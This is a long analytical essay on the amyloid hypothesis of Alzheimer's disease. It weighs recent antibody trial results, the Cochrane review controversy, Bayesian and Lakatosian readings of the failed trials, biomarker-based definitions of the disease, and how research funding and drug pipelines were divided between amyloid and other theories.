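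The reviewers called the effects on cognition and dementia severity "trivial" and the effect on daily function small at best. The antibodies caused brain swelling, visible on scans, in 107 more people per 1,000. The plain-language version, Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, reports 119 cases per 1,000 people on the drugs and 12 per 1,000 on placebo. Only two trials reported swelling with symptoms separately, and in those it affected 29 more people per 1,000. Over 18 months the drugs did not increase deaths or serious adverse events overall. The reviewers concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to help patients meaningfully, and that research on disease-modifying drugs should turn to other mechanisms.

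The Cochrane review angered many Alzheimer's researchers. *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that 12 of the review's 17 trials tested drugs that had missed their main goals, three tested aducanumab, and only two tested drugs that doctors now prescribe. Bart De Strooper of University College London (UCL) said that mixing the failures with the successes "turns therapeutic progress into statistical noise". His colleague John Hardy, co-author of the 1992 article that named the amyloid cascade, objected that the antibodies work in different ways and so should not be averaged together. Jonathan Schott, also at UCL, noted that many of the pooled drugs had little or no effect on amyloid.

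Schott's objection is the most damaging. Solanezumab does not clear plaques, so its failure cannot show that clearing plaques is useless. An average across all seven drugs measures how the class has performed, but it cannot support the reviewers' broader claim about removing amyloid or help a patient decide whether to take lecanemab.

Robert Howard, an old-age psychiatrist at UCL, answered that the effects in the individual trials were also small, at around 2% of the range of the tests, and reached statistical significance only because the trials were so large. Working back from the lecanemab trial's margin of error, the drug's effect of 0.45 points is roughly 0.2 standard deviations. At that size, a treated patient would score better than an untreated one about 55% of the time, instead of 53%. So pooling did hide a real difference between the drugs, but Howard is right that lecanemab's effect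 is small even on its own.

The best results of 17 trials will owe something to luck, which is a reason to expect the true effects of lecanemab and donanemab to be somewhat smaller than the published ones. Luck alone is unlikely to explain their results, though, because both were well beyond the usual threshold for significance and both drugs clear plaques thoroughly.

An antibody that failed later in 2026 adds to the doubts about using plaque removal as a surrogate for clinical benefit. Acumen Pharmaceuticals designed sabirnetug to bind oligomers, the small clumps that many researchers had come to blame instead of plaques. *Sabirnetug Misses Primary Endpoint in Phase 2 Alzheimer Disease Trial* (Walters, 2026) reports that 542 people with early disease took one of two doses or placebo for 18 months. Plaques fell significantly at both doses, but Acumen found no meaningful difference from placebo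 on the CDR-SB. About 10% of treated patients had brain swelling. On October 30 the company announced that it would stop developing the drug.

The sabirnetug trial was the most direct test so far of the theory that oligomers cause the damage, and the result counts against it. But Acumen has not published the size of the differences, and the trial was fairly small. With about 180 people in each group, it would miss an effect on the CDR-SB as large as lecanemab's about half the time. The trial is therefore good evidence that the drug has no large benefit, but it could easily have missed a small one.

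### Does the benefit grow?

Much of the case for the approved drugs now depends on what happens after 18 months. If the drugs slow the underlying disease, the gap between treated and untreated patients should widen each year and could grow from half a point to two points. It should stay about the same if they only give a one-time benefit.

Lilly followed the patients from the donanemab trial for another year and a half, during which the placebo group also received the drug. With no untreated group left, Lilly compared the patients with people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running observational study. According to the company's *Lilly's Kisunla (donanemab-azbt) showed growing benefit over three years* (2025), the gap on the CDR-SB grew from 0.6 points at 18 months to 1.2 at three years. Lecanemab's makers made a similar comparison at five years, and pharmaphorum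 reports that their patients had a 36% lower risk of moving to the next stage of the disease than people in observational cohorts.

These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the original trials. People were not randomly assigned to ADNI or the donanemab trial, and those who volunteer for two years of infusions may differ from those who volunteer to be observed. Lilly's statisticians gave more weight to the ADNI participants who resembled the trial's patients, but they could account only for recorded traits. Dropout is also a problem. Of the 860 people who started on donanemab, 550 entered the extension, and those who left probably included many who were declining quickly or had side effects. The ADNI gap at 18 months, 0.6 points, is close to the 0.7 in the randomised trial, which is somewhat reassuring, but the bias from dropout would grow with time, just as a real benefit would.

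A comparison within the trial is better, because people were at first randomly assigned to get the drug early or to wait. *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer's disease* (Zimmer, Sims and colleagues, 2025) found that over three years, early starters had a 27% lower risk of progressing to a worse stage than those who started 18 months later. Starting early therefore seems to bring an advantage that late starters don't fully recover. Dropout affects this comparison too, since 657 of the 876 people on placebo continued, a noticeably higher share than in the donanemab group. The comparison also doesn't show that the advantage keeps growing.

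### Treating people before symptoms

Every trial described so far, except the atabecestat trial, treated people who already had symptoms. If the weak claim is right, treatment at that stage is too late, and companies need to test the drugs in people who have amyloid but no symptoms yet.

The A4 trial tested this with solanezumab in 1,169 older people who had normal cognition but high amyloid on scans, and followed them for four and a half years. The solanezumab group did no better than the placebo group on the main test of cognition, and if anything declined slightly more. The drug slowed the build-up of amyloid without removing what was already there, and tau increased equally in both groups.

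Another trial, DIAN-TU, tested two amyloid drugs in people from families with mutations that cause early Alzheimer's. Doctors can predict roughly when carriers will develop symptoms, and the evidence for the amyloid hypothesis is strongest in this group. For about four years, 52 participants received solanezumab, 52 gantenerumab and 40 placebo. More than half had no symptoms at the start. Gantenerumab reduced plaques and lowered tau in the spinal fluid, but neither drug slowed cognitive decline, and the solanezumab group declined faster than the placebo group. The trial was small, and so many participants were still well that there was little decline to prevent while it ran.

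Neither trial tested the weak claim fairly. A4 was large and long enough, but its drug doesn't remove plaques. One of the drugs tested in DIAN-TU cleared some plaques, but too few people took it.

TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 comes much closer. Lilly is giving donanemab or placebo to people who have signs of amyloid but no symptoms, to see whether the drug delays symptoms. The registry entry, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease*, lists an enrolment of 2,996, a start date of August 2021 and an expected completion date of November 2027. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) described the trial as still under way in September 2026. If donanemab clears plaques but the people taking it develop symptoms just as often as those on placebo, that will be strong evidence against the weak claim for the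 common form of the disease.

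## Why did failed trials not displace the hypothesis, and was that reasonable?

Every drug trial of the amyloid hypothesis also tests other claims, which philosophers call auxiliary assumptions. Daly, Houot and colleagues (2020), in *Amyloid-β in Alzheimer's Disease*, list those that must be true before a failure counts against the hypothesis. The patients must really have Alzheimer's and be at a stage when treatment can still help, and the drug must attack the right form of Aβ, in the right way and at the right dose. A failed trial shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, so a researcher who trusts the hypothesis can always blame an assumption.

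It is sometimes right to keep a theory when its predictions fail. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was not following the path Newton's laws predicted. They kept Newton's laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. When Mercury also departed from its predicted path, they supposed there was another unseen planet and named it Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. This time the error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's later replaced.

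The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell such cases apart. He argued that scientists protect the core of a research programme by adjusting the assumptions around it. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away existing results. Costa and Liloia (2025), in *Are current etiological theories of Alzheimer's disease falsifiable?*, argue that the amyloid hypothesis has become degenerating. They list what its supporters added as bad results came in: toxic oligomers, a long phase without symptoms, and contributions from tau, inflammation and blood vessels. This list doesn't settle the matter, because Lakatos's test depends on whether the additions led to new predictions and whether any of those came true.

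### Five explanations for failure

The easiest explanation to check was that some participants had no amyloid for the drug to remove. Early trials enrolled people based on symptoms, which can mislead. Pathologists later examined the brains of 22 people from the vaccine trial and found that five had never had Alzheimer's. If five in 22 participants cannot benefit, the average benefit shrinks by a little under a quarter, which could hide a weak effect but not a strong one. Lilly's 2013 solanezumab trial admitted only people with confirmed amyloid, but the drug still failed. Screening did make later trials better tests. The donanemab trial enrolled only people with both amyloid and tau, as Alzheimer Europe's *Eli Lilly announces positive top-line results from the TRAILBLAZER-ALZ2 trial of donanemab* (2023) notes.

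When gantenerumab first failed, Roche blamed a low dose and predicted that a higher one would clear more plaque. The higher dose did, but patients still showed no clear benefit. Biogen's similar explanation for aducanumab's failed trial remains untested.

The claim that drugs had bound the wrong form of Aβ was the hardest to test. Hardy and Selkoe conceded in their 2002 review, which Behl quotes, that nobody had identified the toxic form in the living brain. Researchers could therefore name a different form after each failure. The oligomer version did clearly predict that drugs aimed at oligomers would do best. Crenezumab and sabirnetug, which both target oligomers, showed no benefit. Donanemab binds only plaques and did at least as well as lecanemab, which binds soluble clumps. Supporters can reply that plaques store and release oligomers, so clearing plaques removes oligomers too. That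 may be true, but then success with either kind of drug would support the oligomer theory. So far this is the most degenerating of the five explanations.

The explanation for the failed trials with the best record is that the early drugs cleared too little plaque. Schneider-Joseph points out in *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis* that bapineuzumab, solanezumab, crenezumab and gantenerumab all cleared plaques poorly, so their failure is consistent with the theory. This explanation predicted that drugs that cleared far more plaque would slow decline, and lecanemab and donanemab did. In Lakatos's terms this is progress, because the trials could easily have shown no benefit.

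It is only a partial success, though. The benefit was small, and five of the vaccinated patients progressed to severe dementia with almost no plaques left. Nobody had said in advance how much clearance would be enough. Gantenerumab's 45% reduction looked like a fair test when Roche designed the trials, and it counted as poor clearance only afterwards. If researchers choose the threshold after seeing the results, no failure can count against the theory.

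Supporters can use the last explanation, that treatment came too late, for longer than the others. When drugs failed in people with moderate dementia, companies ran trials in people with mild dementia, then people with memory problems, then healthy people with amyloid. After that, researchers could still propose treating people before amyloid appears. If the explanation is right, drugs should help more at earlier stages, and there is some support for this. Donanemab slowed decline by a larger percentage in people with less tau, and Eli Lilly (2023) reported a 60% slowing among those at the earliest stage of the disease. But people at an early stage decline little even on placebo, so the same difference in points is a larger percentage for them. Verubecestat is evidence against this explanation because it made people without dementia worse, although it may have harmed them by some route other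 than Aβ.

TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 will be the first strong test of whether earlier treatment works. According to its registry entry, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease*, it will follow people aged 55 to 80 for up to 332 weeks, or more than six years.

Costa and Liloia's verdict would have been hard to dispute in early 2019, when no anti-amyloid drug had succeeded in a large confirmatory trial. It looks too harsh now that two have. This change also exposes a weakness that Paul Feyerabend identified in Lakatos's test. A degenerating programme can recover, and Lakatos set no time limit after which scientists should give up on it.

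### How much should ten failures count?

Costa and Liloia propose replacing the question of whether a trial has refuted a theory with Bayesian reasoning, in which each result raises or lowers confidence by a definite amount. The amount depends on how much more likely the result was if the theory is true than if it is false:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if true ÷ chance of the result if false)

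Suppose a researcher starts out 80% confident in the amyloid hypothesis, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the hypothesis is false, a trial of an anti-amyloid drug will fail 98% of the time and succeed by luck the other 2%. If it is true, trials will still often fail, because a drug can be toxic, too weak or given too late. The table shows the researcher's confidence after ten independent failures, for two estimates of how often trials fail when the hypothesis is true.

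| How often a trial fails if the theory is true | Odds after ten failures | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 × (0.80 ÷ 0.98)¹⁰ ≈ 0.53 | about 34% |
| 95% | 4 × (0.95 ÷ 0.98)¹⁰ ≈ 2.93 | about 75% |

Two people can see the same ten failures and reasonably disagree about whether the theory is probably true, because they disagree about the trials. Someone who thinks the drugs had a fair chance of working should have lost most of their confidence in the theory, while someone who thinks the drugs were too weak or given too late should have lost little. But the second view implies that each trial had only a one-in-twenty chance of success from the start, so a researcher who called a trial promising beforehand cannot consistently take that view afterwards.

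Real trials were also not independent. Most enrolled people who already had symptoms, and several used drugs that cleared little plaque. If all ten failed for one shared reason, they count as one failure, and confidence in the hypothesis falls only from 80% to about 77%, even on the harsher estimate. If they count as three separate tests, it falls to about 69%. Treating every failure as separate evidence therefore exaggerates the case against the hypothesis, unless the trials differed in ways that could have changed their results.

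A success counts for much more than a failure in this example. With the 80% estimate, a true theory produces a success 20% of the time and a false one 2% of the time, so one success multiplies the odds by ten. That would raise confidence from 34% to 84%, more than offsetting the effect of all ten failures. This helps explain why supporters felt vindicated by lecanemab. However, the result depends heavily on the 2% figure. If side effects reveal who is on the drug, and this gives a useless drug a 10% chance of appearing to work, one success only doubles the odds and raises confidence to about 51%.

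The example also treats the hypothesis as a single claim, when it contains at least two. Lecanemab's success supports the claim that amyloid contributes to decline in people with symptoms, but it cannot show whether amyloid starts the disease.

Costa and Liloia don't carry out a calculation like this for the theories they compare. They cite a Bayesian reanalysis of the aducanumab trials, which found weak evidence of benefit, or even evidence against it, but their claim that the amyloid hypothesis has become much less plausible is their own judgement. They are almost as critical of its rivals, arguing that nobody has rigorously tested the tau hypothesis against clear alternatives and that the inflammation hypothesis is so vague that it can fit almost any patient. Bayesian reasoning compares theories with one another, so a theory with a poor record can remain the best available if its rivals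 predict even less.

### Did researchers follow one another?

Researchers might also have kept the theory out of habit or deference. Simon Lovestone, a leading Alzheimer's researcher, told the *Financial Times* in 2017 that the field's failing was to have "acted like a herd". Daly and colleagues tested this by studying how scientists cited Hardy and Higgins's 1992 article. They randomly sampled a tenth of the roughly 5,400 papers that cited it, which left 445 papers from 1992 to 2019 after exclusions. Daly then judged whether each paper cited the article as established, as wrong, or without taking sides.

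In the published version, Daly and colleagues report that 62% of the papers cited the article neutrally, 35% cited it favourably and 3% rejected it. In their own conclusions, 65% of the papers favoured some version of the amyloid hypothesis or treatments based on it, and 11% opposed it. Opposing papers didn't seem to be overlooked, since papers with negative conclusions averaged 13.6 citations a year, compared with 7.9 for papers with positive ones. Of the 110 papers that tested the hypothesis with new data, 98 (89%) supported it. Daly and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis had dominated the field and had good empirical support, and that they had found no herd-like behaviour.

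Among papers that cited the article favourably, later ones tended to cite it nearer the start of their reference lists, one sign of growing deference to it as an established authority. The correlation was weak, and papers that cited it neutrally showed no such trend.

This is useful evidence against the idea that scientists repeated the hypothesis without thinking, but it doesn't rule out herd behavior. A scientist can cite a theory neutrally and still work on it because that work gets grants. The sample also leaves out researchers who ignored the 1992 article or left the field, and only one person classified the citations. The 89% figure may reflect strong evidence, or it may be high because positive findings are easier to publish. Nearly every large drug trial failed over the same period, so laboratory success was a poor guide to whether a drug would work in patients.

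### Defining the disease by amyloid

While the trials were failing, the definition of the disease changed. Doctors had diagnosed Alzheimer's from symptoms, and only an autopsy could confirm it. In 2018 a group convened by the US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association published a framework that defined the disease, for research purposes, by biomarkers, which are measurable signs of what is happening in the body, such as amyloid on a scan. Under this framework, a person with abnormal amyloid and abnormal tau had Alzheimer's disease, with or without symptoms. Someone with abnormal amyloid alone had "Alzheimer's pathologic change", an early stage of the same process. Someone with abnormal tau but normal amyloid was classified as not having Alzheimer's.

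In 2024 a group convened by the Alzheimer's Association extended this approach to medical practice and made amyloid more central. One abnormal result on an approved core test was now enough for a diagnosis. The core tests include amyloid scans, certain measurements of spinal fluid, and accurate blood tests for a form of tau called p-tau217. The level of p-tau217 rises with amyloid, and Redacción Médica describes a test from Roche and Lilly that uses it to detect amyloid in people with cognitive impairment. The group advised against routine testing of people without symptoms.

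Critics object that this builds the theory into the definition. If nobody can have Alzheimer's without amyloid by definition, finding amyloid in every patient is no evidence that amyloid matters. They also object to telling healthy people they have a disease, since many healthy old people with amyloid will die before they develop dementia. The International Working Group, a rival panel of specialists, would call most such people "at risk" and keep the diagnosis for those with symptoms.

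The defence is that doctors already diagnose many diseases before symptoms appear, including diabetes and some cancers, and that selecting patients by symptoms alone had put many of the wrong patients into trials. The 2018 group also accepted that plaques and tangles might not cause the disease, but argued that they still distinguish Alzheimer's from other forms of dementia, and that researchers need to know which disease they are studying.

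The charge of circularity is right about one claim but not about the whole hypothesis. "No Alzheimer's without amyloid" is now true by definition, so it can no longer serve as evidence. But a trial can still test whether removing amyloid prevents dementia. Schneider-Joseph, for example, identifies cases of Alzheimer's partly by their amyloid, but then claims that removing the deposits about 15 years before symptoms would have prevented almost all of the tau and dementia. That claim could be false. The definition also means that a scientist who thinks amyloid is incidental must still select patients by it for a trial to count as Alzheimer's research.

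### The case for the hypothesis today

Schneider-Joseph, an engineer who works in AI safety, spent six months studying the Alzheimer's literature. In 2025 he published a defence of the amyloid hypothesis on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author had asked for someone to argue for the orthodox view. In the version he defends, amyloid makes tau spread, and tau kills brain cells. Most people have a little tau in the brain's memory centres by middle age, and it usually stays there. When enough amyloid has accumulated, the tau worsens and spreads across the cortex. This explains why symptoms track tau better than plaques, and why many healthy people have plaques, since they are at an earlier stage.

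Several findings support this order of events. In people with normal cognition, every additional 10 centiloids of amyloid makes abnormal tau on a scan within five years about 2.7 times as likely. Drugs that remove amyloid also lower measures of tau, which would be odd if amyloid were only a by-product. A few people who as children received growth hormone from the glands of dead donors developed Alzheimer's unusually young, apparently because the hormone carried Aβ that seeded new deposits. This last evidence is only suggestive, because there are few cases and the extracts also contained other proteins.

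Schneider-Joseph also answers the old objection that inherited Alzheimer's may be a different disease from the common form. In both forms, amyloid and tau first appear in similar places and then spread in the same order. The tau also folds into the same shape in both, although it takes at least seven other shapes in other brain diseases. This is strong evidence that the two forms share their later stages, but weaker evidence that they share a cause, because different triggers could set off the same process. The tau's shape can't establish a shared cause, since the mild tau buildup of normal ageing has the same shape in people without amyloid.

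He attributes the modest benefit of current drugs mainly to late treatment. Even so, a drug that permanently slowed decline by 30% would give patients about 40% more time at each stage of the disease. He expects much better results from antibodies that enter the brain more easily and that people take ten or more years before symptoms. One candidate is trontinemab, a version of gantenerumab modified to cross the blood-brain barrier.

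He is unusually willing to say what would prove him wrong. He would bet that within 12 years a treatment aimed only at amyloid will slow cognitive decline by at least 75% in a randomised, placebo-controlled trial. He would consider himself refuted sooner if a safe drug cleared amyloid very well in people without symptoms but made no substantial progress towards that figure. TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 could test this.

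### The case against it

Behl accepts that the evidence from inherited Alzheimer's is convincing but doubts it applies to most patients. Old people with dementia usually have several kinds of damage at once, including other clumped proteins, and "pure" Alzheimer's with only plaques and tangles is very rare. Behl thinks a disease with such mixed damage is unlikely to have a single starting point, and that amyloid may become involved late or be a by-product. He wants the field to study much more than amyloid, without ignoring it.

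Behl also uses John Hardy's statements to show how the theory adapted. In 2002 Hardy wrote that the hypothesis had never predicted a match between the amount of amyloid and the severity of dementia. In 2006 he said he had not meant it to be "laid down on a tablet of stone". By 2022 he was saying that researchers no longer believed in a "magic bullet". Behl credits Hardy with candour but observes that amyloid remained the first step in every formal revision. This fits what Lakatos called a protected core. It isn't evidence that the core is false, since astronomers protected Newton's laws in the same way when they found Neptune.

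Karl Herrup, a neurobiologist, called for rejecting the hypothesis in 2015 and returned to the subject in *Disorders of the Nervous System Fallacies in Neuroscience* (2022). He mainly argues that the theory fails two simple tests. If amyloid causes Alzheimer's, people with a lot of it should have the disease, and removing it should stop the disease. But many people with plaques are healthy, and patients keep declining after treatment. Costa and Liloia cite the Mayo Clinic Study of Aging, in which more than 60% of people over 85 had substantial amyloid but fewer than 10% developed dementia. Herrup's argument is very strong against the claim that amyloid drives the disease throughout. It is weaker against the claim that amyloid starts a process lasting 15 to 20 years, because many people who develop amyloid in their eighties will die before that process ends.

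Derek Lowe, a chemist who writes about drug discovery for *Science*, has criticised the hypothesis from the industry's point of view. He argues that supporters responded to each failure by calling for another trial, with a different antibody or earlier treatment, and that it was never clear what result would make them stop. Schneider-Joseph's bet answers this criticism well, but it came more than 30 years after the hypothesis was proposed and after most of the failures.

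The two sides are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. In Alzheimer's Society's *New Cochrane review of amyloid targeting Alzheimer's disease treatments*, the charity's research director defends the approved drugs but expects patients to need a combination of treatments aimed at different processes. Schneider-Joseph is also optimistic about drugs against tau. One of them, diranersen, has since had an encouraging result. Volpe (2026) reports in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* that after 96 weeks, people on one dose level had declined 1.09 points less on the CDR-SB than those who started on placebo. This does not settle the dispute, because a tau drug should work whether or not amyloid makes tau spread.

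### Belief and the next trial

It was reasonable to keep believing that amyloid starts the disease, because the genetic evidence was strong and no trial had tested the claim fairly. But after plaques had disappeared from some vaccinated patients' brains and their dementia had still progressed, it was much less reasonable to believe that amyloid is the main driver of the disease in people with symptoms.

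Running more trials of the same kind is harder to defend than either excusing the failures or counting them against the theory. In the Bayesian example, someone who assumes that such trials fail 95% of the time even when the theory is true remains 75% confident in it after ten failures, but would give an eleventh trial only about a 4% chance of success. Someone who thinks the trials were fair tests is only 34% confident in the theory, but would give the eleventh trial about an 8% chance. Both should have preferred to test a drug already known to clear plaques or to treat people much earlier. Lilly instead tested solanezumab, which does not clear plaques, in a third large trial in patients and then in healthy people with amyloid. When both trials failed, critics could count the results as further evidence against the hypothesis, but supporters could still dismiss them.

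## How much of the money and the drug pipeline went to amyloid?

Published estimates of amyloid's share of Alzheimer's research range from under 14% to 90%. Most are compatible, because they count different things in different years.

The highest estimate is a guess by Raymond Tesi, a biotech executive who was trying to finance a drug against brain inflammation. Two other estimates concern the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research and the parent body of the National Institute on Aging. *Blots on a field?*, by the journalist Charles Piller (2022), reported how much NIH spent on projects that mention amyloid. The Alzheimer's Association's *Contrary to Clear, Verifiable Facts, Secretary Kennedy Continues to Repeat Harmful Myths* counts projects that had amyloid as their therapeutic target. For drugs, *The highest clinical trial failure rate for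 any disease in modern medicine* (Guth, 2026), an opinion piece with its own dataset, sorted 497 finished trials by mechanism. *Alzheimer's disease drug development pipeline* (Cummings, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorted every drug then in a registered trial the same way.

| Estimate | What it counts | Amyloid's share |
|---|---|---|
| Tesi | All spending in 2015 that assumed removing amyloid was the route to success | 90% |
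| Piller | NIH Alzheimer's spending in 2022 on projects that mention amyloid | about half |
| Guth | Mid-stage and late-stage trials that ended between 2010 and 2026 | 31% |
| Cummings and colleagues | Drugs in active trials in January 2025 | 18% |
| Alzheimer's Association | New NIH Alzheimer's projects, 2014–2023, with amyloid as the therapeutic target | under 14% |

Tesi's figure is the least reliable. He gave no calculation, and he had an interest in showing that investors neglected ideas like his. The figure is probably too high for research as a whole, though it may be close for drug companies' spending on their largest trials at the time.

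### What a grant that mentions amyloid pays for

The $1.6 billion Piller reported is 48% of the $3.31 billion the National Institutes of Health recorded as Alzheimer's spending in 2022. But a project can mention amyloid without testing the amyloid hypothesis. A study of inflammation that scans participants to confirm they have plaques would count, and so would a project designed to show that plaques are harmless. Because the 2018 research framework defined the disease partly by amyloid, few later studies of patients could avoid mentioning it. The 48% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of the share of funding that depended on the theory.

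Piller also reports that annual NIH support for a narrower category, studies labelled "amyloid, oligomer, and Alzheimer's", rose from almost nothing in 2006 to $287 million in 2021. That was about 9% of NIH's Alzheimer's spending that year, a large share for one version of the amyloid hypothesis.

The Alzheimer's Association's 14% is probably too low, because "therapeutic target", on a plain reading, leaves out laboratory work on how amyloid forms and harms cells. The figure also counts projects instead of dollars, so a small laboratory grant counts as much as a large trial. The Association published it to rebut Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, who had told Congress that for 20 years NIH directed Alzheimer's research to one hypothesis and shut down the others. Kennedy's claim is false as he put it, since roughly half of the money in 2022 went to projects that didn't mention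 amyloid. But the Association's ten years begin in 2014 and so leave out the period when critics say the focus was narrowest.

In NIH's list of the trials it was funding in September 2022, amyloid's share depends on which trials are counted. The National Institute on Aging was paying for 59 early drug trials, of which eight tested amyloid drugs and seven tested drugs against inflammation. It was also paying for seven late-stage drug trials, four of which tested amyloid drugs. Another 152 trials tested exercise, cognitive training and other treatments that aren't drugs. Amyloid therefore accounted for 57% of the late-stage drug trials, 18% of all the drug trials and 6% of all the trials.

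The Alzheimer's Association's own grants are harder to classify. Its *Portfolio Summaries* put 41% of the projects it newly funded in 2024 under the biology of dementia, a category that combines amyloid with tau, inflammation, genetics and other topics.

### Many small trials and a few huge ones

A drug usually goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase 2 looks for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit, and Phase 3 tests whether the drug works in a large group. Guth's 497 trials were all in Phase 2 or 3. Of these, 153 tested amyloid drugs and only 23 tested drugs against tau. Another 93 tested drugs that act on neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Guth says these drugs only manage symptoms. Without those 93 trials, amyloid's share rises from 31% to 38%.

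Counting trials also ignores their size. Suppose a field runs three amyloid trials with 2,000 people each and seven other trials with 200 each. Amyloid accounts for 30% of the trials but 81% of the participants, and probably a similar share of the cost, since treating, scanning and following patients is expensive.

Guth reports that 11 of the 12 largest Alzheimer's trials targeted amyloid. The exception, a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone, was the largest, with 3,494 people. However, his list covers only trials that sponsors terminated, so it leaves out large trials that ran to completion. It also includes three extensions, in which people from earlier trials continued or started treatment. A fairer list would drop the extensions and add the main lecanemab and donanemab trials, along with two trials of the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide that enrolled 3,808 people between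 them. Amyloid drugs would then account for ten of 13 trials. Even that list is incomplete, but it still supports Guth's main point that amyloid dominated the largest trials much more than it dominated trials overall.

The difference in amyloid's share between early and late stages had narrowed by January 2025. Cummings and colleagues found that 25 of the 138 drugs in trials targeted amyloid, including seven of the 31 in Phase 3. Eleven of those 31 were meant to improve thinking or relieve symptoms such as agitation. Amyloid drugs made up about a third of the other 20, which were intended to slow the disease itself. Only one drug in Phase 3 targeted tau.

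### How the mix changed

Cummings and colleagues have published their count every year since 2016. According to the Alzheimer's Association's press release on the latest edition, *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026), amyloid's share of the pipeline fell from 33% to about 20% in ten years, while tau and inflammation each rose from 6% to about 20%.

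Other summaries of the 2026 edition give somewhat different figures. UNLV, the lead researcher's university, puts amyloid at 18%. *Current Clinical Trials of Alzheimer's Drugs* (2026) repeats the release's figures but also breaks down all 158 drugs, with amyloid at 16%, inflammation at 18% and tau at 9%. Some of the percentages may cover only drugs meant to slow the disease, but that would not fully explain the difference between the tau figures. Amyloid's share has clearly fallen by any of these figures, but tau's may have risen much less than the release suggests.

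The number of amyloid drugs in trials also fell, so companies adding other drugs doesn't fully explain amyloid's smaller share. According to the release, the number of drugs in trials grew by 35% over the decade, which implies about 117 at the start. A third of those, or about 39, targeted amyloid, compared with between 25 and 32 in 2026.

Most of the decline came before 2022. *Tau and neuroinflammation in Alzheimer's disease* cites the count for January of that year, when 20 of 143 drugs, or 14%, targeted amyloid. The biggest shock in those years came when Biogen stopped its aducanumab trials in 2019. *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline 2020* (Sabbagh, 2020) reports that many companies that had invested heavily in amyloid then had to ask whether it was still a viable target, and that the remaining beta-secretase inhibitor programmes ended soon afterwards. When Biogen revived the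 drug later that year, the field regained its enthusiasm "overnight". By 2025, with lecanemab and donanemab approved, amyloid's share had recovered slightly to 18%.

Amyloid's share of the drug pipeline fell after trials failed and rose a little after trials succeeded. This counts against lock-in for the pipeline as a whole, because a locked-in field would have kept the share steady whatever the trials showed. But the share fell slowly. Semagacestat, bapineuzumab and solanezumab had all failed in large trials by 2013, yet amyloid drugs still made up a third of the pipeline in 2016. Some of the delay was unavoidable, but companies also started several very large amyloid trials between 2014 and 2016.

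### Was there too little money to spread around?

Some leading amyloid researchers say the field's focus was narrow because funding was scarce. Paul Aisen of the University of Southern California has argued that NIH's Alzheimer's budget was far too small for many years, and that reviewers had a duty to choose the most promising studies. Dennis Selkoe also blames low funding from the 1980s through the 2000s, though he concedes that the field would be further ahead if it had done broader research.

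NIH's budget for Alzheimer's research was small, and then it grew quickly. The Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Realizing the National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) gives NIH's spending as $503 million in 2012, $2.4 billion in 2019 and more than $3.9 billion in 2026. A lower figure of $425 million is also cited for 2012. The totals have included related dementias since 2015, but this explains little of the growth, because Alzheimer's alone accounted for $3.31 billion of the 2022 total of $3.51 billion.

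Tight budgets explain why every theory received little money, but not why amyloid received such a large share. Even in 2012, a tenth of the annual budget would have given other theories about $50 million, too little for many large drug trials but enough for a good deal of laboratory work. A funder with little money has a reason to finish one promising project before starting five. That argument was reasonable in the 1990s, when the genetic evidence was new, but it weakened as the failures accumulated.

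If a shortage of money had been the main cause of the focus on amyloid, research should have broadened as funding grew. There is some evidence that it did. In 2022, projects that did not mention amyloid received about $1.7 billion, more than three times NIH's Alzheimer's budget ten years earlier. NIH also lists 18 drug candidates that reached human trials with the National Institute on Aging's support, and only three target amyloid. But without a comparable count of amyloid projects for 2012, we can't tell how much amyloid's share changed.

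The scarcity defence is weakest for the drug trials, because companies pay for most of them and the size of NIH's budget could not have forced those companies to choose amyloid. Cummings and colleagues found that industry sponsored 62% of all active trials in 2025 and 75% of those in Phase 3.

### Why companies followed one another

A trial that will probably fail can still be a sensible investment for a company. Suppose a late-stage trial costs $400 million and a successful drug would earn $10 billion. The company would break even on average if the trial had a 4% chance of success, which is about the chance the committed believer in the earlier example would give an eleventh trial after ten failures. The numbers are invented, but an effective drug for a disease with millions of patients would be worth a great deal, so even a company with serious doubts about amyloid had a reason to continue.

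The companies made this calculation separately, but they were all relying on the same theory. If ten trials tested unrelated ideas, each with a 4% chance of success, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would work. That chance is lower if all ten would fail should a shared assumption be wrong. No single company had much reason to care about this, because a failed trial would lose it $400 million whether or not the others relied on the same theory.

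Companies also took advice from the same people. Tesi recalls that every drug company asked leading academics what to do, and because most of those academics favoured amyloid, every company got the same answer. He says he approached Lilly, Novartis and venture capital firms about inflammation and could barely get a meeting. Daniel Alkon, a former NIH laboratory director, met a similar response with bryostatin, a compound that preserved synapses in mice. He says executives at one large company were interested only if he could show that it was superb at stopping amyloid. Both men were selling something, and investors turn down most start-ups in any field, so their difficulty finding support doesn't by itself show a preference for amyloid. Alkon's account does suggest one, because the executives judged the compound by its effect on amyloid instead of its effect on memory.

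Amyloid also had a practical advantage. US regulators approved the first tracer for amyloid scans in 2012 and the first for tau scans in 2020. For those eight years, a company with an amyloid drug could use an approved scan to select patients and check whether the drug was removing amyloid, while a company with a tau drug had no approved equivalent. This was a good reason to prefer amyloid drugs, but the most popular theory was easier to test simply because researchers had already invested in measuring amyloid.

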